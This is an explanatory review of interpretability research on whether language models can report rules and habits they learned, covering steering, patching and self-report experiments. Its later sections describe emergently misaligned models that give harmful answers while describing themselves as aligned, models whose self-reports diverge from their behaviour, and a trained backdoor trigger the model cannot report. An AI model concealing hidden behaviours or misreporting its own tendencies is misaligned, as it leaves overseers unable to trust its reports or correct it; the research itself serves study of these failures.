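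A swap can also work indirectly, and researchers can block the indirect route by clamping chosen coordinates, which means holding them at the values they had in an unmodified run. In 90 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate concept, swapping the part of the concept inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the part outside it did so in 28 per cent. When researchers clamped the concept's J-space coordinates, the second figure fell to 6 per cent. Most of the outside part's effect had apparently come from later layers working out the new concept and writing it into the J-space.

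For f, clamping could distinguish a shared state from simulation. The experimenter would swap the rule but hold any internal answers for f(0) and f(1) at 2 and 5. If the description still changed to "times four", the model did not get it from those answers. Clamping a suspected second copy of the rule would similarly prevent an imprecise edit from altering both copies. However, a clamp blocks only the routes the experimenter has identified.

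### How these measurements can mislead

Two tasks can overlap because they use components that every task uses. In the three-component example, suppose translating a menu has scores of (0.85, 0.15, 0.05). Its cosine with decisions is above 0.99, higher than the 0.98 for reports, so the 0.98 would not be evidence of a special connection between reports and decisions.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits for six tasks in five models. A circuit is a small set of components that appears to be responsible for a behaviour. With one attribution method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Yet on most tasks the circuits had passed the usual test, which is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size.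 A comparison between decisions and reports therefore needs an unrelated task as a control as well as random components.

The measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to different tasks found circuits with an overlap of 0.56. Connections may be more informative than components, because *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that different tasks reuse many of the same components but connect them in partly different ways.

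Overlap can also be an accident of how networks store information. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so one component may carry several unrelated features. For example, the same component could carry the multiplier during a calculation and the tone of voice during a description. It would score highly for both tasks even though they didn't rely on any shared knowledge of f.

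Examining smaller units makes it easier to tell the circuits for different tasks apart. When Li and Subramani examined individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's. But only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole. Swaps partly avoid this trade-off because they target a particular piece of content instead of everything a component does.

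Interventions can also put a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disc's edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it could activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway might produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted.

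The risk is greater when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that patching a single learned direction often changes a model's output more than replacing the whole activation. In a small model judging film reviews, patching the direction moved the answer three times as far. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2, so the large effect doesn't mean the direction has isolated the concept more cleanly. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole. Swaps that succeed only at more than normal strength are also weaker evidence about how a model normally works. In one set of experiments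 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, doubling the strength raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101 out of 192.

Attribution patching also wrongly treats the network as linear. Suppose a component's effect follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a patch moves x from −6 to 6. The output rises by 0.995, but the curve is almost flat at −6, so attribution patching, which uses the gradient there, estimates a rise of only 0.03. *AtP* (2024) describes errors of this kind in the attention mechanism, which cause attribution patching to miss important components.

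Averaging the gradient at several points along the way gives a better estimate. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced this method for finding circuits. On the S-shaped curve, seven evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.996. In Atkinson and colleagues' results, the difference in cosine between the two groups of models was 0.10 or less with one to three points, but at least 0.26 with four or more. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds unreliable estimates by calculating the largest missing term in the approximation, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. If this term is about as large as the estimate, the component needs a more exact measurement.

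### What would be convincing

A convincing demonstration of shared structure for f(x) = 3x + 2 would start by locating the rule using only the model's calculations, because a search that used its descriptions might find a direction that controls only the wording. The experimenter would then swap "times three" for "times four" and test the model on tasks not used in the search. The model should now answer 42 for f(f(2)), give 7 as the input that produces 30, and describe the new rule. It should still answer 15 for three times five, and its answers about a second learned function should stay the same. If either of these changes, the swap may have altered the model's general concept of three or something it needs for every function.

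The swap should have no more effect than replacing the whole activation, and the description should still change when the experimenter clamps the simulated answers and any second copy. Researchers also need evidence from models they haven't edited. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activations of individual neurons, and required the reports to match both natural and inserted values. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports often matched the natural values but not the inserted ones, so the models were relying on correlated cues. If reports matched the inserted values but not the natural ones, that would suggest that a model can detect a disturbance but can't read its normal state. For f, an unedited model should therefore also report whichever rule it learned.

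Finally, the experimenter should repeat the tests on a model that calculates f correctly but describes it inaccurately. Swapping the rule in that model should change its calculations but leave its description as inaccurate as before. If the description changed to match the new rule, the shared state could not explain the difference between accurate and inaccurate reports.

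## Models that state a rule learned only from examples

Researchers have trained models on examples of functions such as 3x + 2 and then asked them for the rule. Much of this work uses tasks from *Connecting the Dots*, whose 2024 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now, but the experimental designs and controls are still useful.

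### Hidden functions and unnamed cities

In the functions task, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, each with a meaningless six-letter name, for inputs between −99 and 98. The training data also included sums and compositions for eight of the functions, but no definitions. When asked for a definition, the model wrote correct Python code for most of the simple functions, and in a separate run it handled large constants, as in x + 883. It did less well on more complex affine functions, the family that includes 3x + 2. It could also invert functions. But for functions that appeared in training only as inputs and outputs, it beat the baseline by just 6 per cent on composition and 20 per cent on addition and subtraction.

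GPT-3.5 could therefore state many rules that it could barely combine. One internal state could still underlie both abilities, although we might then expect them to be similarly strong. Composing two functions without writing out the steps takes skill as well as knowledge of the rules, which could explain the gap.

A model might answer "x + 14" for every function and be right about one of them by luck. Treutlein and colleagues therefore also asked about the other names and used the rate at which the model gave the same definition as a baseline. A model that always gives the same one of the 19 definitions has an average baseline of one in 19, or about 5 per cent. Scoring above this baseline shows that the model has tied a definition to a particular name.

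In the cities task, GPT-3.5 learned distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". These were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. Afterwards the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It also gave the right local food a probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Its distance estimates were off by an average of 283 kilometres for faraway cities, and by more for cities closer than 2,000 kilometres. Treutlein and colleagues think the model had trouble producing distances outside the range it had practised. So describing what was learned is evidently not always the hardest kind of generalisation.

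The same experiments give some evidence against simulation, in which a model silently works out several outputs and infers the rule from them. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse than after fine-tuning, and essentially failed on the cities task. A model that can't infer a rule from examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it from examples it generates internally. The evidence is weaker for functions, where the model did beat the baseline with examples in the prompt.

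Models may also find it easier to state a rule that was given a name in training. In another task, each training example showed three input–output pairs from one of two unnamed functions. GPT-3.5 learned to produce the right mix of outputs almost perfectly, but it was poor at picking the two functions out of five, though better than the baseline. It may have learned the functions in a form that only prompts like the training examples could activate.

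GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on untrained questions in all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, even though it was no better at the trained task in three of them. In those three, its advantage must have come from something other than learning the examples more accurately. General skill at unfamiliar questions is an obvious candidate.

### Models that describe their own habits

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues extended the approach from hidden facts to a model's own behaviour. They trained models to take the risky option in economic decisions, to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word that it can't say itself. The models could describe these habits, although nobody had trained them to.

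Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tasks on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, to find out how small a change is enough for a model to describe its trained habit. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured how often the answers reflected the habit. With an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, on a single layer, the rate was 100 per cent for risk, 85 per cent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 per cent for two secret words. With adapters of rank 32 on every layer, the rates were 100, 82, 72 and 68 per cent, in the same order.

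A rank-1 adapter outputs b(a·x), where x is the input and a and b are vectors fixed by training. Since a·x is a single number, the adapter can only add a multiple of b to the activations, whatever the text. Changing the activations along this one direction was therefore enough to produce the self-descriptions.

A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such models also describe themselves as harmful. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained the models on correct versions. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation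 of 0.79.

But the second round of training changed the ratings more than the behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The harmfulness score counts the worst of ten answers, so it stays high even if a model misbehaves only occasionally. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the correction worked.

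In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, then asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when given ten attempts at each test question, the legal and security models gave at least one harmful answer to 92 and 97 per cent of the questions respectively.

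These two models are a problem for the argument that models can report knowledge they use widely, because their harmful tendency affected their answers on many subjects but not their self-descriptions. A defender could reply that answering questions is a single kind of task however many subjects it covers, just as speaking is one kind of task that uses knowledge of grammar. But that doesn't explain why the financial, sports and medical models, whose harmful behaviour was about as broad, did describe themselves as misaligned.

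Internal measurements don't explain it either. Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, including those that described themselves accurately. They suggest that the accurate models may have adopted a malicious character and answered questions about themselves as that character would, which they could do without inspecting their internal states. Such answers could still be grounded if the same representation of the character produces both the harmful behaviour and the answers.

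### One nearly constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adapters of higher rank often push activations in much the same direction whatever the text. Such adapters can respond differently to every text, whereas a rank-1 adapter can push activations only in one direction or its opposite. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on risky or safe choices, on the functions and cities, and on taking risks only after a trigger phrase. Their adapters had rank 64 and changed only the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token's vector separately. An adapter on one layer was enough for the model to describe its attitude to risk and the function 3x + 2. The best layer was the 22nd for risk and the second for the function.

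They then measured what an adapter added to the activations. They took the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet, recorded the vector added at each token, and compared all 780 pairs. The cosine similarities almost always had a magnitude close to 1. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in many different directions, but after training this one pushed the activations along nearly the same line, even on text unrelated to the task.

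Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour is called steering. If v is the steering vector and α its strength, each activation h becomes

h′ = h + αv.

To check that the adapters worked this way, Wang and colleagues extracted a vector from each one, for example by scaling the 20 vectors it had added on the training example to equal length and averaging them. They then added this vector to the original model. When added in early layers, the vector for the function also led the model to describe the function correctly, though less reliably than the adapter did.

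Finally, they replaced the adapter with a random vector and trained only that vector, using the same examples. For risk, they added it at the last token before the model's answer, and for functions and cities they added it only at the tokens of the invented name. These vectors did as well as the adapters or better on the tests of whether the model could state its attitude to risk, describe the function or identify the city. Bozoukov and colleagues obtained similar results for insecure code and the secret words.

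Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the concept it needs, and that circuits for many tasks use this representation. Training finds a vector that moves the activations towards it, and everything that depends on the representation changes together. If the model already represents caution, for example, moving the activations towards that representation would make the model both choose safe options and state a preference for safety.

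If they are right, fine-tuning reuses existing concepts, which would support the argument for a shared basis. The success of a single vector also makes it less likely that the model has separate copies of what it learned, one for making choices and one for describing them. The vector could still be the sum of a part that affects choices and a part that affects descriptions, but training rewarded only better choices, so a part that affected only descriptions would have arisen by accident.

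### Does training reuse an existing concept?

The most direct support for the hypothesis comes from the vectors for caution. Wang and colleagues multiplied them by the matrix that normally turns a model's final activations into token scores, a method called the logit lens. The ten highest-scoring tokens for one vector included "lowering", "cautious" and Chinese, Kannada and Russian words for reducing something, as well as "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo showed no such pattern; its top tokens were fragments such as "teger". This isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, because the logit lens shows only what a vector would do if it went straight to the output, and the vector for Tokyo still had many layers to pass through.

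For cities and functions, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious vectors, which are differences between activations. For example, the obvious vector for turning "City 12345" into London is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the invented name. Adding this difference works well in early layers. For functions, a trained vector was no more similar to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Training from different random starting points also produced vectors that were not very similar to one another.

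These findings rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which each concept has one direction and training finds it. A weaker version is still possible. Different vectors in an early layer could lead later layers to the same representation, just as different descriptions of Paris do. The vectors could also have a low cosine similarity overall but share a small part that produces most of their effect, as the J-space part of a concept vector does for reports. Researchers could test this by comparing the activations several layers after each vector is added and checking whether swapping the content there changes both the model's calculations and its description.

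The failure of larger adapters is a more serious problem. When Wang and colleagues put adapters on every layer, the models had almost no success on the tests for functions and cities, although single-layer adapters trained on the same data did better. They argue that single-layer adapters avoid overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new cases. There are only 198 whole numbers from −99 to 98, so a large adapter has room to store the answers one by one. A single vector doesn't, which may be why training it uses an existing concept. If so, the premise that training favours one widely readable copy holds when capacity is tight, but not in general.

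GPT-3.5 did learn to describe functions and cities through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so such failures aren't inevitable. But Treutlein and colleagues could not see the service's training method, which makes it hard to tell why GPT-3.5 succeeded.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that one concept of risk affects both a model's choices and its self-descriptions. They used four open models without fine-tuning them. They built some steering vectors from the models' own choices, by contrasting situations in which a model was more or less inclined to take risks, and others from descriptions of a risk-taking person. They then added each vector while the model played a card game or a balloon game, and separately while it answered questionnaires about itself. They counted an effect only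 if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

The vectors built from choices changed the model's play in all 16 tests. The change was typically 42 standard deviations, compared with only 1.8 for the questionnaire answers. The vectors built from descriptions of people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the play in none.

Vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other, so they apparently carried something closer to "turn over more cards" than a general taste for risk. This fits the argument better than it seems to, because if the argument is right, a model should be unable to report knowledge that narrow. Descriptions of risk-takers had no reliable effect on play, which is harder to explain because they should activate a general concept of risk. The models' decisions in these games may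 depend on something other than the concept they use when talking about risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could strengthen a link that is weak in the original model. The variety of the training examples might affect whether this happens. Betley and colleagues' risk task used many different scenarios, and a vector that meant only "turn over more cards" would not have helped with most of them.

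### A trigger the model could not report

In the backdoor task, Gemma was trained to behave differently only when a trigger phrase was present. It learned this almost perfectly with either adapters or steering vectors, including on examples it had not seen. Unexpectedly, the trained model did worse than the original when asked whether it had a backdoor.

Surprisingly, a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, which Wang and colleagues explain in terms of attention. Each token has a query vector q, each earlier token has a key vector k, and the larger q·k is, the more information the model copies from the earlier token. Leaving aside some rescaling, adding a steering vector v changes the query to q + Wv, where W is the matrix that produces queries. This increases the dot product by (Wv)·k. If the increase is large only for the trigger's key, the vector makes the model copy information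 from the trigger when it is present, and has little effect otherwise. The copied information might happen to push the model towards risk. In support of this explanation, Wang and colleagues found that restoring the original queries throughout the network stopped the trigger from working.

On this account, no part of the model needs to represent the rule "take risks if the phrase appears". The rule exists only in the interaction between the query and the key, so the mechanisms that produce the model's self-reports may have no representation of it to use. The rule would then be a good example of knowledge confined to one pathway. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that the model also can't use the rule for anything else, such as predicting how a copy of itself would respond to a given prompt.

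Another possible obstacle is that the relevant state is inactive when someone asks about it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied seven hidden behaviours in versions of Qwen3-14B, such as replying in French after a rare string. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by comparing the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts. They trained an adapter to answer general questions about the model's behaviour, with a penalty whenever the cosine between the activations and that direction fell below 0.2. A second penalty kept the model answering in English when it described its French replies.

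The adapters produced correct reports of all seven behaviours, but none with a random direction in place of the real one. The direction may carry the subject matter of the fine-tuning data as well as the behaviour. But some reports also described broad misalignment that was not obvious from the data, which a summary of the subject matter would have missed.

If Kutsyk and Zieliński are right, a model can report content only if that content is both in a readable form and active when the question arrives. A constant steering vector is always active, which may be one reason models report a general taste for risk so much more easily than one that depends on a trigger.

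A model may also need help with the act of reporting. *Introspection Adapters* trained a single vector across many fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B with known habits, and the vector raised the rate of correct self-descriptions to about 2.4 times the baseline. Because every model received the same vector, the information about each model's particular habit must already have been in the fine-tuned model. By contrast, Bozoukov and colleagues' vectors seem to supply the content of the description. Their vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and adding a risk vector made a model describe its code as insecure only about 20 per cent of the time. A drawback of the *Introspection Adapters* method is that models without the habits used in training often claim to have them.

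### Whether "I am risky" is about the model

A model with a constant push towards risk might say "I am risky" because it has detected something about itself, or just because the concept of risk is unusually active. Many of the test questions can't distinguish these explanations. Bozoukov and colleagues ask "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a model that was simply more inclined to say "risk" would pass. Similarly, a model with an active concept of "ring" would do well when asked for the secret word it was trying to get someone to say.

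Descriptions of functions are less open to this objection. The baseline in *Connecting the Dots* checks that the model gives a definition for the right function name, and Wang and colleagues added their function vectors only at the tokens of that name. The equivalent check for self-descriptions is to ask the model about someone else. If steering also makes the model describe a cautious accountant as preferring risk, its answer about itself is weak evidence of how it represents itself.

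In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples or rewards that led it to avoid five ingredients in recipes, including garlic and butter. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 per cent. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named fewer of the five than before training. The average fell from 0.48 to 0.16 after training on examples and to 0.07 after training with rewards. The model also mentioned these ingredients less often when asked what a professional chef would use. It included at least one of them for 93 per cent of dishes before training, 36 per cent after training on examples and 14 per cent after training with rewards.

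These results come from one small model, but they are what one would expect if training had made the words for the ingredients less likely instead of teaching the model a fact about itself. Making "risk" more likely also makes a model more likely to call itself risky, and making "butter" less likely makes it less able to say that it avoids butter. The effect of training on the words could explain both self-reports. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, it predicted its own choices correctly 87.8 per cent of the time, against 77.4 per cent for a guess based on how often it avoided each one. However, listing the ingredients it would use is close to performing the trained task again, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model can describe the rule.

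A steered model's statement "I am risky" can still be grounded, because the vector causes both the risky choices and the description, and removing it would remove both. The statement therefore meets Atkinson and colleagues' definition of introspection if the choices really are risky. It doesn't meet Lindsey's stricter requirement, because these experiments don't show that the model internally represents being in that state, rather than just being in a state that makes it talk about risk.

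The difference matters when something other than the model's behaviour activates the concept. For example, Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors from descriptions of risk-takers made models describe themselves as more risk-taking without reliably changing how they played. By combining these vectors with ones built from the models' choices, and reversing one of the two, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks. Reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of such combinations, depending on the model.

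## Correct choices that come before accurate self-reports

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) taught models preferences that consisted of five random numbers, then asked the models for the numbers. This is a more demanding test than asking a model whether it is risky, because one unusually active concept can make a model call itself risky but can't supply five separate numbers. Atkinson and colleagues later repeated the experiment on open models, where they could look inside for the cause of accurate reports.

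### Five random weights

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each shopping for something different. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character took the option with the higher score on

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅.

Here each x is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these attributes. A condo at 0.9 for area and 0.8 for height scores 72 − 48 = 24 on them, while one at 0.5 for area and 0.1 for height scores 40 − 6 = 34. Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceilings, which we would not predict from common sense.

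The training data contained 50 choices per character and never stated a weight. Afterwards, the researchers gave the models 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. This method finds the weights ŵ that best fit

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ŵ₁d₁ + … + ŵ₅d₅)),

where each d is the difference between options A and B on one attribute. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models could apply the preferences to new options.

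In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for a character. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation, or guessed them from what most buyers like. The original models' answers to the same questions, before fine-tuning, correlated with the fine-tuned models' choices at only 0.10 and −0.01.

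Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the research on self-report. They also point out that an outsider who can collect the model's choices can estimate the weights too, so the reports don't show privileged access relative to that outsider. A blog post about the work, also called *Self-interpretability* (2025), leaves open whether the reports come from the process of choosing or from "cached self-knowledge", a separate stored description. The post adds that the results were similar when models chose for themselves, so the results aren't limited to questions about fictional people.

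### What practice at reporting improves

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation they cite from studies of people is about 0.80.

The training also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had taught them. For these characters, the models chose according to their own ideas of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The accuracy of their reports rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The training data did not mention these characters, so it could not have taught the models descriptions of these weights. The training must have improved something more general.

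The training may have improved the models' access to their own preferences, or it may have improved their understanding of the question. Asked how heavily it weighs price on a scale from −100 to 100, a model that strongly prefers cheap goods might answer 80, meaning that price matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80. Fifty correct examples would teach it the sign convention. Researchers could check this by scoring the signs and sizes of the reported weights separately. If most of the improvement is in the signs, the models may have had the information before training.

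### A long gap between choosing and reporting

Atkinson and colleagues used the same design with Qwen3, a family of open models, at sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models only on choices, and in the main experiments the models answered without writing out their reasoning. They scored decision performance as the correlation between the intended weights and those behind the model's choices, and faithfulness as the correlation between the weights behind the choices and those the model reported.

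Models of every size eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but their faithfulness varied. Before training, all but the smallest were somewhat faithful, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences moved their choices away from common sense, and faithfulness fell, beginning to recover only in the 32-billion-parameter model.

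In a further run of that model, with better training settings, accurate self-reports came long after good choices. At step 1,000, after about 320 choices per character, decision performance was 0.82 and faithfulness was 0.25. By step 3,000, after about 960 choices per character, decision performance had risen by only 0.10, to 0.92, while faithfulness had risen by 0.58, to 0.83, although the training included no self-reports. Weaker choices probably don't fully explain the low faithfulness at step 1,000, since GPT-4o's choices were about as good, at 0.84, and its faithfulness was 0.54.

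Atkinson and colleagues liken the delay to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. But here the model could already handle new choices before it learned the different task of reporting on itself accurately.

This run is better evidence that the delay can happen than that it is typical, because Atkinson and colleagues selected its settings from 15 random combinations, using the average of decision performance and faithfulness at step 2,000. The delay is also not universal. When they trained Google's Gemma-4 models, faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model ended with decision performance of at least 0.9 and faithfulness of at least 0.8. All the other runs with strong decision performance, including those of a smaller Gemma-4 model, had faithfulness of 0.3 or less. Training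 runs that produce similar choices can therefore produce reports that differ greatly in accuracy, and long training does not explain accurate reports in general.

These results rule out the simplest version of the link, that a model able to apply what it learned to new cases can also report what it learned. At step 1,000, the Qwen model could choose correctly between washing machines it had never seen, but its account of how it chose was mostly wrong. The fully trained 14-billion-parameter model never learned to report its preferences. If a model could automatically report the state that guides its new choices, accurate reports should have appeared as soon as accurate choices did.

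Correct choices that come before accurate self-reports are only limited evidence against the argument that widely usable knowledge should be reportable, because they don't show that the knowledge is widely usable. Choosing between two new washing machines is the same task as in training, with different numbers, so a pathway that serves only this task could do it. The argument would be much weaker if the model at step 1,000 could also use Gregor Samsa's preferences to write him a product recommendation, or to predict how much extra he would pay for a quieter machine. Atkinson and colleagues tested only choices and reports.

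Another of their results suggests that the information was at least partly accessible at step 1,000. When they let the same model write out its reasoning before answering, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, with no early collapse. The model might have written out hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them, as an outsider would. Or writing might have given its early layers access to something that only its late layers had computed. This was a single run without error estimates, and it can't distinguish these explanations.

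### The move to earlier layers

To find out what had changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's contribution from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on through all 64. In another series of tests, they started from the last layer. If the adapter's information about preferences is mostly in layers 30 to 40, removing the first 29 should barely affect performance, which should then collapse over the next 11. They marked the layer at which each score was halfway between its starting and final values. In the faithful model, these halfway points came five to six layers earlier.

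After further training, the model's choices as well as its reports came to depend on earlier layers. This helps to distinguish a shared state from separate copies, because if the training had only added a second copy of the preferences for use in reports, the choices could have kept using the original copy in the later layers.

Storing a preference in early layers could help a model report it, because within one pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A mechanism in layer 38 can use what earlier layers have written, but nothing that first appears in layer 49. This limit also applies to attention, since a layer can take from previous tokens only what earlier layers have computed for them. If the mechanisms that turn a preference into a number are in the middle layers, they cannot use preferences that first appear in the last few layers. Writing out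 its reasoning could let the model get around this, since each token it writes goes back in at the first layer.

Atkinson and colleagues tested the idea by controlling where the 14-billion-parameter model could store preferences. When they trained adapters on all 40 layers, the model made good choices but its self-reports were poor. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its choices were still good, with decision performance of at least 0.75, and its reports became much more faithful. When they instead froze the early layers and trained only the later ones, faithfulness was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen.

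The adapters for the first 20 layers and the last 20 have the same rank, so a smaller adapter does not explain why the reports were more accurate. This is the paper's best evidence that location matters, because the researchers chose in advance which layers to train instead of comparing models that happened to differ.

The experiment also counts against the premise that training favours a single, widely readable copy. With all 40 layers available, the model could have stored the preferences early, where it could use them in self-reports, but training on choices didn't make its reports accurate. The 32-billion-parameter model did store its preferences early, for unexplained reasons.

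### Reports that are worse than chance

With training on all layers, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report liking what their choices avoided. Because the weights were random, reports unrelated to the learned preferences should have had an average correlation of about zero with the choices. The correlation between two unrelated sets of five numbers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance would typically move the average over the 32 characters in this test by only about 0.5/√32, or 0.09. But every model was tested on the same characters, so an unlucky sample could have lowered several scores together.

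If the scores are too low for chance to explain, information about the preferences must be reaching the reports with the wrong sign. Such reports would be grounded but unfaithful, since the model's preferences would be causing it to misdescribe them. This would mean that a state can cause a report without making it true.

Negative scores also suggest another explanation for the freezing experiment. Perhaps the fully trained 14-billion-parameter model has usable preferences in its early layers, but changes in its late layers distort its reports. Freezing the late layers would then help by preventing the distortion. Atkinson and colleagues similarly suggest that the model holds both a faithful early representation and an unfaithful late one, while the smaller models have only the unfaithful kind. They describe this as speculative. One test would be to switch off the fully trained model's late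 adapters only while it is reporting. If its reports became accurate, the faithful early representation was already present in the trained model.

### Comparing the parts behind choices and reports

If faithful models use one representation for both tasks, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both. To check this, Atkinson and colleagues froze the 32-billion-parameter model at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained a very small adapter on each frozen "backbone" to learn one new character. They did this for many characters, pairing adapters that had the same character, data and settings and differed only in the backbone. They kept the 32 pairs in which both adapters reached a decision performance of at least 0.9, and faithfulness was above 0.9 on the late backbone and below 0.3 on the early one.

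They then used attribution patching to score how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The difference was 0.21 in a check that used ten random pairs and none of the selection rules.

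In both groups, the adapter's effect on reports peaked at layer 38. Its effect on choices also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful group, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful group. So the reports seem to use the same part of the network in both groups, while the unfaithful models' choices use information that arrives 11 layers later.

Atkinson and colleagues checked these scores with cross-task patching, in which they switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in faithful adapters, which the researchers regard as consistent with more sharing.

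However, this test measures whether the adapter's effect returns, not whether the report becomes accurate. An unfaithful adapter may change the reports only slightly or haphazardly, leaving little meaningful effect to recover. Some of the gap could therefore result from the inaccurate reports rather than cause them. The researchers also used random matrices as a baseline but not an unrelated task, so some of the sharing may not be specific to choices and reports.

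### One comparison repeated 32 times

A more serious weakness is that every faithful adapter uses the late backbone and every unfaithful one uses the early backbone. The late backbone had received three times as much training, which could have changed it in many ways besides making its reports faithful. For example, longer training might make any two tasks share more components. The 32 pairs show that the difference between these two backbones holds for many characters, but they are much weaker evidence about whether faithful and unfaithful models differ in general, because there is only one model of each kind. The confidence interval has the same limitation, since it reflects variation between characters and not between backbones.

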